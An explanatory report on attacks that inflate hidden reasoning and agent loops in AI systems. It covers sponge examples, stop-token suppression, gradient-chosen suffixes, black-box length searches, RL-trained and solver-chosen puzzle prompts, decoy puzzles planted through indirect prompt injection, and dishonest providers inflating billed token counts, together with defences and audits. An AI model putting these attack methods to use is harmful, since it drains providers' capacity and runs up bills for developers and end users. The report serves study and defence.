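# Attacks that inflate hidden reasoning and agent loops in AI systems

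## How reasoning models and agents spend computing

An energy-latency attack is an input designed to raise the energy, time or money an AI system spends, whether or not it changes the answer. Researchers first described such attacks around 2020, on translation programs and similar software. Newer attacks target reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, and agents, which are models that act in repeated steps, calling outside software and reading the results. Both can do a lot of computing for a single request, and the company that runs the model, the business that builds a product on it, or the person who made the request pays for it.

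Inference-time computing is the computing a model uses when it runs, as opposed to the computing used to train it. Developers have deliberately let it grow because longer reasoning and more steps often give better results. Whether that growth also gives attackers more opportunities depends on what causes a model to use that computing.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or a piece of one, and providers bill by the token. The model first processes the whole input in a single pass, called prefill. It then writes the output one token at a time, a phase called decoding, and each token depends on the text before it. Decoding ends when the model emits a stop token, which marks the text as complete, or when the output reaches a maximum length set by the operator. So the length of an answer, and with it most of the cost, depends on what the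 model writes along the way.

Output usually costs more than input because the two phases use the hardware differently. Prefill works on all the input tokens at once and keeps the arithmetic units of a graphics processor (GPU) busy. Decoding leaves most of them idle because the processor must fetch the model's weights, its billions of stored numbers, from memory at every step. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured the energy gap on two small open models, serving one request at a time. With 1,000 tokens of input, one output token took about 850 times the energy of one input token under well-optimised serving software. Under a plainer set-up the ratio was between roughly 150 and 230, mainly because reading the input took more energy.

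The gap in price is far smaller. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) lists prices per million tokens of $5 for input and $30 for output on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, $3 and $15 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $2 and $12 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a newer and more capable model, lists $8 and $40. Output therefore costs customers five or six times as much as input, rather than hundreds of times.

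Much of the difference comes from batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that they share each read of the model's weights. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for a model with N weights of p bytes each on a GPU that reads B bytes and performs C operations a second. One decoding step for a batch of b requests takes max(pN/B, 2Nb/C) seconds, the longer of the time to read the weights and the time to do the arithmetic. Dividing by b gives the GPU time per token. Up to a batch of b = pC/2B, each added request reduces the GPU time per token without slowing the other requests. With 16-bit weights on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, that limit is about 300 requests. In a fuller model, Erdil estimates that a 70-billion-weight model uses about 17% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity when generating output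 and probably 50% or more when processing input, which would make input about three times cheaper to serve.

### The key-value cache

A server often can't run batches of 300 requests, because each request also needs its own memory. To choose the next token, a model uses every earlier token. At each layer, it needs two lists of numbers for each of those tokens, a key and a value. The server stores these in the GPU's memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. *KARA* (2026), a paper on compressing such caches, estimates that a cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 20 gigabytes in Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory in total.

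A long output leaves less of this memory for other users' requests. According to *AbridgeKV* (2026), the cache, rather than the weights, limits how many long-reasoning requests can run together. In a *ReasonAlloc* (2026) test on a single 24-gigabyte card, the largest workable batch fell from four requests to two when outputs grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. By Erdil's arithmetic, halving the batch doubles each token's share of the work of fetching the weights, so a long request makes the other requests' tokens more expensive to generate as well as its own.

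A request's total memory use over time also grows faster than its output length. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) models a request with L input tokens as occupying L + j + 1 token-sized slots of memory after it has written j tokens. The sum over an output of n tokens is nL + n(n+1)/2. For an input of 1,000 tokens, increasing the output from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the memory held over time by about 40. When memory runs out, the server has to evict a request in progress, discard its cache and restart it later. The same paper shows mathematically that, even without an attacker, ordinary traffic made up of similar requests can fall into a cycle of such evictions that reduces the server's throughput by up to half.

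### Reasoning, and the agent's cycle

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes while working towards an answer, before it writes the answer. The model generates them through the same decoding process as its other output, and they take up space in the same cache. When the provider withholds them from the user or shows only a summary, they are called hidden reasoning, but the customer usually still pays for them.

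The number of tokens a model writes varies widely from task to task. *BeaconKV* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, averaged 4,069 tokens of output on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 13,459 on AIME24, a harder contest. Output length also matches difficulty only loosely. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), cites work in which reasoning models wrote long and repetitive working for sums as simple as 2 + 3.

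An agent adds a second open quantity. Suppose that a programmer asks one to repair a failing test in a software project.

1. The program around the model assembles the context, meaning everything the model gets to read at this step: the request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools.
2. The model reads the context, reasons, and writes a tool call, a request to outside software. Here it asks to run the test.
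3. The outside software runs the test and returns an error message, which goes into the context.
4. The model reads the longer context, reasons again and asks to open the file that the error names. The file's text joins the context in turn.
5. The cycle repeats through an edit, another run of the test and perhaps a second edit. When the test passes, the model writes a closing reply with no tool call in it, and the agent stops.

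A stop token ends each of the model's turns in this cycle, but only a reply without a tool call, or a limit imposed from outside, ends the task. If the agent takes k steps and writes r tokens at each, it writes kr tokens in total, and nobody fixes either number in advance. Eight steps of 500 tokens make 4,000; twenty steps of 2,000 make 40,000, for what may have looked at the outset like the same job. (The agent also has to take in its growing context at every step, which adds to the bill.)

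Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent also reads error messages, web pages and files that come from people other than the user. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such content, and the model reads them while serving someone else. The attacker does not need an account with the service and never has to send it a request.

### Sponge examples and their successors

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, introduced the term "energy-latency attacks". They searched for inputs of ordinary size that would make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. In some experiments they had access to the model's internals (a white-box attack), and in others they could only measure time or energy (a black-box attack). On language models, the inputs they found often raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold, partly because odd strings of characters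 break into many more tokens than familiar words do, and partly because the outputs were longer. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, inputs of 50 characters raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and the translations ran to thousands of characters. The energy use of image classifiers rose by only 1 to 3%, because a classifier returns one label for an image of fixed size, which leaves an attacker few ways to increase the computation.

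Later work went straight for the stop token. NMTSloth, an attack on translation models from 2022, searches for tiny edits to a sentence that make the stop token less likely at each position. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey, report that changing a single character or token raised processing time on an ordinary processor by between 85% and 3,153% across three public systems. The room for this came from loose settings: of 1,455 public translation models that the NMTSloth team checked, 1,370 had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a normal translation needs. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, did the same to image captioning with changes to the picture too slight for a person to see. The number of decoding steps rose by up to 483.86%, and the delay by up to 290.40% on a GPU. (The paper's abstract attaches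 the larger figure to delay, and Gu and colleagues repeat it that way, but the breakdown in its introduction gives it to the steps.)

In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) extended the method to vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text. They had full access to four open models and adjusted each image to delay the stop token and make the wording less predictable. With output capped at 512 tokens, these verbose images made captions on average 7.87 times longer on one image collection and 8.56 times longer on another, and energy use and delay rose roughly in line with length. The increase varied widely between models. On the first collection, BLIP's captions grew from about 10 tokens to 319, while InstructBLIP's grew from 64 to 140.

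In all of these attacks that had a large effect on generated text, the user could see the extra output. A user who submits 50 characters and gets back thousands will notice, and so will one whose caption describes things that are not in the picture, as the verbose captions often did. Shumailov and colleagues proposed a remedy that suits such attacks, which is to measure how much computing normal inputs use and cut off anything well above that. Reasoning models and agents make it harder both for users to notice the waste and for a cut-off to catch it. The extra length can be in reasoning that the user never sees, while the answer stays short and correct. Attacks with this result are called answer-preserving. In an agent, the extra work can be spread over many steps of ordinary size, so that only the total looks unusual. A cut-off is also hard to set when the same model's normal output averages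 4,000 tokens on one mathematics test and 13,000 on another, because a limit high enough for the hard problems leaves plenty of room to inflate the easy ones.

### Terms for the harm and its size

Denial of service means making a service slow or unavailable to others by exhausting its capacity. Classical attacks do this with floods of requests or oversized messages. Gu and colleagues point out that an energy-latency attack needs only a request of normal size that triggers an abnormal amount of work, so it can get past filters that count requests or measure their length. Heavy reasoning can also exhaust capacity without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disruptions at the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to a surge of users combined with an underestimate of how much computing its reasoning would need.

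Denial of wallet means running up the victim's bill while the service keeps working. The same attack can cause this or a denial of service, depending on who controls the computing capacity. A hospital that runs a model on its own four GPUs will see requests queue up, while a start-up that pays a large provider by the token may notice nothing until the invoice arrives.

An attack's strength is usually measured by its amplification factor, which is consumption under attack divided by a stated baseline. Gu and colleagues define it strictly, as the attacking input's consumption divided by the median consumption of harmless inputs matched to it in task, model, settings, hardware and load. If the attack alters a known harmless input, they use the original as the baseline. Other papers divide by the length of the attacker's own prompt, which can give a much bigger number. If a prompt of 100 tokens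 draws 20,000 tokens from a model that normally writes 4,000 on such questions, the factor is 5 by the first method and 200 by the second. Even with the same method, the factor depends on how much the model normally writes. BLIP's captions grew about 32-fold and InstructBLIP's about twofold, largely because BLIP's were so short to begin with.

Length alone does not show what kind of failure has occurred, so Zhang and colleagues separate two patterns. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and stops normally, but writes far more than the task needed. In unbounded drift, the text no longer progresses towards a stop, because the model repeats itself or agents keep triggering one another. Some cases begin as overthinking and turn into drift, and the survey classifies those by whatever mainly keeps them going. The distinction can be hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues count attacks through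 retrieved documents as overthinking, although some of these give the model an irrelevant puzzle, which takes it off the task. Presumably they belong there because the model finishes the puzzle, answers the user and stops.

This difference affects what a reported inflation factor means. The extra computing caused by an overthinking attack depends on the attack itself, and an experiment can measure it. Drift tends to continue until it reaches a token budget (a cap on the tokens that a response, a step or a whole task may use) or some other limit. The reported factor is then largely the ratio of that limit to a normal output, as Gu and colleagues note of attacks that reach the configured maximum. Doubling the limit would come close to doubling the factor, even if the attack stayed the same.

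## Reasoning that is billed but not shown

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for a model's reasoning at the same rate as its answer, but none of them lets customers read the reasoning in full. The customer is usually a developer, a business whose product sends requests to the model through the provider's programming interface (API) and uses the replies. The product's end users often see less of the reasoning than the developer does.

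### What the providers charge for and what they show

According to OpenAI's developer guide, a single response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The API doesn't return their text, but each response includes a usage report with their exact number, and some models provide a summary of the reasoning if the developer asks for one. If the reasoning reaches the output limit before the answer begins, the developer receives an empty reply and OpenAI still charges for the input and the reasoning.

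The rules for Claude are much the same. By default, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field in place of their reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw text, and they pay the same either way. A sample usage report in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. Google likewise charges for all of Gemini's reasoning tokens along with its answer tokens, returns at most a summary of the reasoning, and reports the reasoning token count in a separate field.

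Developers can't always avoid these charges by switching reasoning off, because Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't offer that option.

All three companies can also send the developer an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the developer passes back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. A developer may therefore store the whole trace without being able to read it. Developers can also be charged again for old reasoning. Most recent Claude models keep it in the context, and Anthropic bills it as input on each later request. Google also bills the encrypted copies as input when a developer sends them back.

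Providers withhold the text for several reasons. Competitors could use it for distillation (training a model to imitate another model's output), and OpenAI describes its restrictions on reusing encrypted reasoning as safeguards against this. Anthropic says it wants to prevent misuse, and that an application can start showing the answer sooner if it doesn't have to receive the reasoning first. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* that raw traces are long and full of false starts, that they could help people bypass a model's safety training, and that hiding them lets a provider change its system without disturbing customers. Some Claude models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer if asked.

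The provider can see the trace, the token count and the load on its machines. The developer sees the count and perhaps a summary. The developer decides what the end user sees, which is often just the answer and the time it took to arrive. That delay gives the user some indication of how long the hidden reasoning was. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, 500 reasoning tokens take 5 seconds and 7,000 take 70.

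### What a longer trace costs

Suppose a provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These prices are illustrative, though close to real ones. A request has 1,000 input tokens and gets a 200-token answer. An attack raises the reasoning from 500 tokens to 7,000.

| | Normal request | Inflated request |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1,000 tokens) | $0.0050 | $0.0050 |
| Reasoning (500 or 7,000 tokens) | $0.0125 | $0.1750 |
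| Answer (200 tokens) | $0.0050 | $0.0050 |
| Total | $0.0225 | $0.1850 |

The reasoning grows 14-fold but the cost only about 8-fold, because the input and the answer cost the same as before. A longer input lowers the cost factor further. If the request included a 20,000-token document in place of the 1,000-token input, the same attack would raise the cost from $0.1175 to $0.28, or about 2.4 times. The attack adds $0.1625 in both cases, so a smaller factor doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss.

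If the conversation continues and the model keeps its earlier reasoning in context, the 6,500 extra tokens add $0.0325 of input to each later request. After five more requests, they have cost as much again as they did when the model wrote them. (Discounts for input that the server has already processed would reduce this.)

The ratio of reasoning tokens to answer tokens would not necessarily reveal the attack. The inflated request has 35 reasoning tokens for every answer token, and Sun and colleagues found averages between 25 and 46 on four OpenAI models in 2025, with no attacker involved.

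### Who bears the cost

Under per-token billing, the developer pays the extra $0.1625. At 10,000 requests a day, inflating all of them would raise the daily bill from $225 to $1,850. The provider collects that money, but the price may not reflect the extra work. The inflated request uses about 35 times as much cache memory over time as the normal one, by the formula given earlier, but brings in only 8 times the revenue. Where memory is scarce, some of the burden therefore falls on the provider and its other customers.

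A flat subscription shifts the loss to whoever sells it. Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month and buys its tokens from a large provider. A subscriber who makes 600 normal requests costs the start-up $13.50. If an attack inflates all of them, the cost rises to $111 and the start-up loses $91 on that customer. When the model's own provider sells the subscription, the provider bears the loss in computing capacity.

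End users bear part of this cost through usage limits and credits. Sun and colleagues give the example of Manus, an agent service that in 2025 sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. An inflated task on such a plan could use up credits meant for another. Sun and colleagues also note that users of these services can rarely work out what a single task cost.

A company that runs an open model on its own hardware pays for electricity and GPU time rather than per token, but it can read the entire reasoning trace.

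### An attacker, a dishonest provider or a wordy model

When a usage report lists 7,000 reasoning tokens and the developer expected 500, there are at least three possible explanations. An outsider may have supplied content that lengthened the reasoning. The provider may have reported tokens that the model didn't need to write, or never wrote. Or the model may have overthought the problem, as reasoning models often do.

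The bill is the same in all three cases, but they differ in whether the model generated the billed tokens. It did generate them under an outside attack or ordinary overthinking, so the provider's count is correct. For this reason, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes honest over-reasoning from its study of overcharging and treats it as an efficiency problem.

A dishonest provider could overcharge in two ways, which Sun and colleagues call naive and adaptive inflation. In naive inflation, the provider reports a false token count. If the model wrote m reasoning tokens and the provider reports M, the overcharge is (M − m) times the price of a token. In adaptive inflation, the provider pads the trace with filler that takes little computation to produce, such as repeated steps or loosely related text, so that the trace matches the reported count. Sun and colleagues also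 count hidden instructions that make the model reason at needless length, although in that case the provider does run the computation it bills for.

One run of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculate that overstating the hidden tokens in such a run by 30% could add more than $12,000 to the bill. They warn about incentives but don't accuse any company of overstating tokens.

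Developers can check whether a document is inflating the reasoning by repeating the request without it. If the reasoning becomes much shorter, the document is a likely cause. They would need several repeats, since reasoning length varies even between identical requests. Response time is a rough check on naive inflation, because 7,000 real tokens should take much longer than 500. A busy server can also slow a response, so a single measurement would prove little.

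### Auditing a count without seeing the text

Researchers have proposed ways to check a provider's count while keeping the trace secret. In CoIn, the system that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed, a trusted third party does the checking:

1. The provider cuts the trace into blocks. For each block and each token it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, using a model that the auditor has chosen.
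2. It turns these embeddings into short digital fingerprints, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. It gives that last fingerprint to the auditor. Any later change to the trace would produce a different one.
3. When a user disputes a bill, the auditor requests the data behind a random sample of tokens and recomputes the final fingerprint, which should match.
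4. Two small neural networks then estimate whether the sampled tokens belong in their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If the sample looks suspicious, the auditor examines further blocks, and it flags the provider if none of them resolves the doubt.

The fingerprints address naive inflation, and the relevance checks are meant to catch padding. Sun and colleagues took real traces from the open model DeepSeek-R1 and inserted fake tokens, some random and some copied from related text. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated traces when the fake tokens outnumbered the real ones three to one, but only 40.1% when the fakes amounted to 10%. It also wrongly flags some honest traces, partly because real reasoning includes stretches that contribute little to the answer. When tested separately, the check of blocks against answers correctly cleared 87.9% of genuine samples. CoIn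 requires the provider's cooperation throughout, and the tests used simulated fraud rather than actual bills.

Predictive auditing requires less from the provider. Wang and colleagues trained small language models to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from a prompt and its answer. An auditor can then compare the estimate with the bill. The best versions came within 33% of the true count for about 88% of general questions, 65% of coding problems, 64% of mathematics problems and 60% of medical questions. A simpler program that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer did so for 27% of mathematics problems. The method could therefore catch a 14-fold exaggeration, but a single bill that is 20% too high would fall within its usual error. Estimates over many requests are more useful because some of the errors cancel out. The provider still has to release sample reasoning traces for training.

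In May 2026, Hoque and colleagues showed that a dishonest provider can defeat audits of both kinds, because the provider supplies the evidence. They argue that a dependable check must tie the count to the computation, for example by using secure hardware that certifies what the model ran or by having a third party run the request again.

Even an exact token count would not protect a developer from an outside attacker, because the model really does generate the extra tokens. If an attacker plants a decoy problem, an irrelevant but laborious puzzle, in a document that the model reads, the reasoning trace will be unusually long for its answer and mostly unrelated to it. Predictive auditing and CoIn check for these signs of fraud, so an honest provider might well fail the audit.

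### Does hiding the trace make the attack work?

These attacks work whether or not the reasoning is visible, because the model uses compute to generate the tokens either way. Anthropic's billing rules reflect this, since leaving out the summary reduces delay but not cost. An open model that displays all of its reasoning would generate the same number of tokens on the same text. The older attacks on translation and captioning programs also succeeded with all of the output visible.

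Hiding the trace mostly makes the attack slower to notice and its cause slower to find. An end user who saw the model working through an unrelated puzzle might stop the run. When the trace is hidden and the answer is correct, the user's only clue is a longer wait, which a hard question or a busy server could also cause.

The developer is better placed, because every response includes the number of reasoning tokens. But when a Claude response is streamed, that number appears only at the end, after the model has generated the tokens. The developer also has to look at individual requests, because the total can hide an attack. If an attack inflates 1% of the 10,000 daily requests in the example above, the bill rises from $225 to about $241, which could easily pass for an ordinary busy day. A list of the most expensive requests would show the problem at once, because a hundred of them would cost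 8 times the usual amount.

That list would still not explain why those requests were expensive. A summary might, since Anthropic's summaries are meant to preserve the main ideas of the reasoning and should mention a planted puzzle that took up most of the trace. But developers have to request summaries on the newer models, and a person or program then has to read them. Full traces would also have to be read, and nobody reads 10,000 of them a day, so publishing them would mainly help developers who set up automatic checks.

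Hiding the reasoning does little to hinder attackers. Anyone with an ordinary developer account receives a count of reasoning tokens for each request, and can use it to measure whether a text makes the model reason longer. Only the provider could routinely compare a long reasoning trace with the task that led to it. Under per-token billing, the provider is paid for the extra tokens, so its reasons to check are indirect: crowded servers and customers who complain about their bills.

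## Prompts designed to make a model reason too long

An attacker can waste a provider's computing power by opening an account, sending a prompt that makes the model reason for far longer than usual, and ignoring the answer. The provider has to supply the computing power, and other customers on the same servers may have to wait. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and in several published attacks the prompt is a legitimate puzzle with a correct answer.

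### Overthinking without an attacker

Reasoning models sometimes waste computing like this on their own. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues described cases in o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. They were testing attacks meant to make the models answer wrongly or break rules, and most of these worked less often when the models reasoned for longer. But at every requested level of reasoning effort except the lowest, the attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs that used the most computing than in the typical run. In those longest runs, the models seemed to have got stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers called this "nerd sniping", a joking term for derailing a clever person with an irresistible problem.

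They hypothesized that an attacker could cause it deliberately. They had not designed their attacks to lengthen reasoning, so the comparison showed only that very long traces and successful attacks tended to occur together, and a confusing question could produce both. A more direct sign came from their automated attacker, a language model that invents attacks and revises them after each failure. It sometimes arrived at a "distraction attack" that kept the target model busy with something irrelevant, which could make that model use an abnormal amount of compute.

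*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) measures overthinking by deliberately triggering it. The benchmark, whose name stands for "Don't Reason", has 150 prompts that a person can deal with in a sentence, because they refer to documents that don't exist, contain contradictory arithmetic or leave out information needed for an answer. When the researchers gave a sample of the prompts to colleagues, 80% of the replies were 20 words or fewer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, an older model without such reasoning training, and usually did worse.

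One prompt describes a recipe that uses 200 millilitres of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, yet the frosting uses 70 millilitres. A mid-sized model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output identified the contradiction early, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. Another prompt asks for the colour of some stage curtains that it never describes. A smaller model wrote over 27,000 tokens and repeated one block of text 120 times, while GPT-4o needed about 300 tokens to reply that nobody could know. The milk example is overthinking in the sense used earlier, and the curtain example looks more like drift.

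The factor of 70 is relative to the length of GPT-4o's output, which the researchers took as the length a prompt needs. They also chose their starting prompts partly because models had failed on them, so the benchmark describes bad cases. When they added instructions on how to handle such questions, the excess fell to between 2 and 20 times. Reasoning models also write more on ordinary questions. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested 53 models on basic mathematics and found that reasoning models wrote about 6,780 tokens on average, compared with 378 for standard models, and scored worse. An attacker can design prompts that add to this tendency, and how much they add depends partly on how much the attacker can learn about the model.

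### Suffixes chosen with the model's internals

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, assumed full white-box access to two small open models, versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. They added ten tokens to the end of each mathematics question, chosen using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. These tokens made the model more likely to imitate a long sample answer and to write words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. They also made the model less likely to write the tokens that end the reasoning and the answer.

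On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens in the Llama model and from 169 to 1,531 in the Qwen model. These are the attack's headline 3-fold and 9-fold increases, which count only reasoning tokens. The answers became shorter, so total output grew only about 2.5-fold for Llama and 3.6-fold for Qwen, and energy use grew 2.7-fold and 3.2-fold. Accuracy on the 50 test questions rose from 70% to 92% for Llama and from 82% to 88% for Qwen, so some of the extra reasoning was probably useful.

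The suffixes worked less reliably on other models. Those made with the Qwen model lengthened OpenAI's o3-mini's output about 2.5-fold but the full DeepSeek-R1's by only a fifth. Those made with the Llama model slightly shortened DeepSeek-R1's output. Si and colleagues suspect that the results depend partly on whether the two models divide text into tokens in the same way, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen do.

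### Searching by output length alone

On a commercial service, an attacker sees only the text that comes back and how long it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, designed a search that needs nothing more. Text is awkward to search because it consists of separate words. Replacing one can change the output length abruptly, and without access to the model no gradient indicates which replacement to try. Their program searches among lists of numbers instead:

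1. It takes a short list of numbers and expands it by a fixed random rule into the much longer list that represents a full prompt. A 100-token prompt can take about 400,000 numbers, too many to search directly.
2. It converts the long list into the nearest real tokens, using the vocabulary of a model that the attacker can inspect.
3. It sends the resulting prompt to the service and counts the tokens in the response.
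4. It adjusts the short list in a direction that seems to lengthen the response, and repeats.

Li and colleagues report finding prompts that produce excessively long outputs on services built on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. To measure the effect on other users, they ran a model on a private server with 16 AI accelerators. Five attack requests a minute increased response times up to 100-fold and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the server ran out of resources and stopped. The paper's introduction attributes the 1% figure to the private server, though the abstract could be read as applying it to commercial services. The same five requests a minute would be a tiny part of the load on a provider with thousands of accelerators.

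*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second black-box search, which changes the logic of mathematics problems. The program splits each problem into its premises and its final question, then deletes premises, inserts premises from other problems, or attaches one problem's question to another's premises. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the versions that draw the longest responses and the most words of hesitation, combines them, and tests the results again. In a test on competition problems, scoring both length and hesitation produced much longer responses than scoring length alone, which seemed to favour simple wordiness. The attacked problems often have no correct answer, but an attacker who sends them from their own account does not need one.

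The headline result is that DeepSeek-R1's longest response to an altered competition problem was 26.1 times as long as its longest response to an original one (12,206 tokens versus 467). Its average response grew by a similar factor, from 355 tokens to 8,817. On the same problems, OpenAI's o3 went from 416 tokens to 1,618, a factor of 3.9. Across all the models and problem sets, the average grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 25.

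Much of that spread comes from the baselines. Qwen3-Thinking averaged 3,618 tokens on the original competition problems, ten times as many as DeepSeek-R1, so its increase to 13,007 is only 3.6-fold even though its attacked responses were longer than DeepSeek-R1's. Baselines can also differ within one paper. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 normally averaged 202 tokens on a set of simple word problems in one experiment and 685 in another. The same attacked response would therefore have an inflation factor more than three times as large in the first experiment as in the second.

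The search takes about 60 queries to the target model. Wang and colleagues also ran the search on a small open model instead of the target, then sent the best resulting prompts to the larger models. This made average responses to the simple word problems 2.3 to 8.1 times as long.

### Training a model to write the prompts

Searching for these prompts by testing each one on a real model gets slower as the prompts improve, because better prompts make the model reason for longer. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven increasingly effective prompts on a server with eight GPUs, and each took between 23 and 191 seconds. Their search predicts the result instead, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

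The predictor is a small neural network that estimates how long an open model will reason, based on the model's internal state just after it has read the prompt. It was trained on the recorded reasoning lengths for many prompts. A second reasoning model then learned to write puzzles by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a long predicted reasoning trace and for variety, and no reward if the puzzle exceeded a length limit. On prompts outside its training data, the predictor's estimates correlated only moderately with the real lengths (about 0.56, where 1 would be perfect). That was enough because the reinforcement learning depends mostly on identifying which of two prompts will take longer, and the predictor got this right 71% of the time.

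Liu and colleagues tested the puzzles on seven open models and three commercial ones, without access to the commercial models' internals. The abstract includes numbers from two different runs, which are easy to mix up. In one run, prompts were limited to 256 tokens, averaged 181 tokens, and produced 18,759 tokens of output, a ratio of 104 to 1. The widely quoted ratio of 286.69 comes from the other run, which had a limit of 128 tokens and in which prompts of about 60 tokens produced 17,096 tokens.

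The 18,759 tokens can look enormous or fairly modest, depending on the comparison:

| Baseline | Average tokens | Factor for 18,759 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's own prompts | 181 | 104 |
| Responses to SimpleQA, short factual questions | 1,158 | 16 |
| Responses to SimpleBench, everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 | 4.4 |
| Responses to AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 11,926 | 1.6 |

The paper also says the attack draws 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries, which matches the average of the SimpleQA and SimpleBench results. The last row is the most useful for judging how much the training adds, since an attacker can copy a contest problem from the internet for free. The contest problems already drew 97 times their own length in tokens.

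The averages also hide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 24,701 tokens on the 256-token prompts and 9,591 on contest problems, while GPT-5 produced 6,783 and 2,222. Kimi K2, which the researchers class as a standard model, produced fewer tokens on the 256-token prompts than on the contest problems. One open model came close to 32,000 tokens on nearly every puzzle in the 128-token run, so its result mostly reflects the maximum output length.

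A filter for improbable text can catch suffixes like those of Si and colleagues, which look like gibberish, but ReasoningBomb's puzzles read like ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues combined such a filter with a language model that judged both the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of output. The combination flagged 1.6% of the attacks and 1.1% of genuine contest problems, so it barely distinguished them. The same judge model, GPT-4o, did somewhat better in a later test by other researchers, flagging 6 of 30 ReasoningBomb prompts without seeing any output. A stricter filter would also block legitimate requests, because an honest user with a difficult puzzle might well send the same text.

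### Puzzles chosen by a solver

*SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, August 2026), the source of that later test, describes an attack that needs no language model to prepare. The attack uses Sudoku grids and zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house and what they own. Conventional programs called SMT solvers can solve both quickly. They try a value, follow its consequences, and go back when they reach a contradiction, which they count as a conflict.

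Language models use similar trial and error, but they write it out in words. In traces from DeepSeek V4 Pro, proposing values, checking them, finding contradictions and revising earlier choices made up 85% of the reasoning on Sudoku and 96% on zebra puzzles. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to write more on puzzles that caused the solver more conflicts. Their program starts with a solved puzzle, hides part of it, and repeatedly swaps one clue for another. It keeps a swap if the puzzle still has exactly one solution and the solver meets more conflicts than before. An ordinary processor took an average of 36 seconds to prepare a Sudoku and 46 seconds for a zebra puzzle.

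Seven models from 2026 wrote an average of 71,079 tokens per Sudoku and 76,362 per zebra puzzle. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 124,522 tokens per zebra puzzle, while GPT-5.5 wrote 31,029. ReasoningBomb prompts drew an average of 26,411 tokens from the same seven models, ranging from 2,491 on GPT-5.5 to 69,644 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a prompt that works well on one model may do little on another. The zebra puzzles drew the longest responses, but their ratio of output length to prompt length was 78, compared with 271 for Sudoku, because a zebra puzzle needs a long list of clues.

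Most of these tokens come from asking a language model to solve a large logic puzzle in words, and the solver adds a smaller share. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 puzzles of the same kind with few conflicts, it still wrote about 21,000 tokens per Sudoku and 22,000 per zebra puzzle. Using the solver to choose puzzles with many conflicts raised these counts by 35% and 40%, respectively.

A model with access to tools can avoid this long reasoning by writing a short program. On OpenAI's website, GPT-5.5 reasoned for an average of 144 seconds on the difficult Sudokus, and for 315 seconds when the prompt told it not to use code or an outside solver. The most effective defence therefore doesn't let the user decide whether a solver is used. Yang and colleagues set up a version of GPT-5.5 that passed Sudokus and zebra puzzles to a conventional solver even when the prompt forbade it, and returned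 the solver's answer directly. Average token use fell by 90%, from 29,622 to 2,918. This works only if the provider recognises the type of puzzle, and many other problems need a long search. In a small trial with graph colouring, where neighbouring points on a network must have different colours, a hard example took 35,712 tokens and an easy one 20,127.

### Encodings, personas and backdoors

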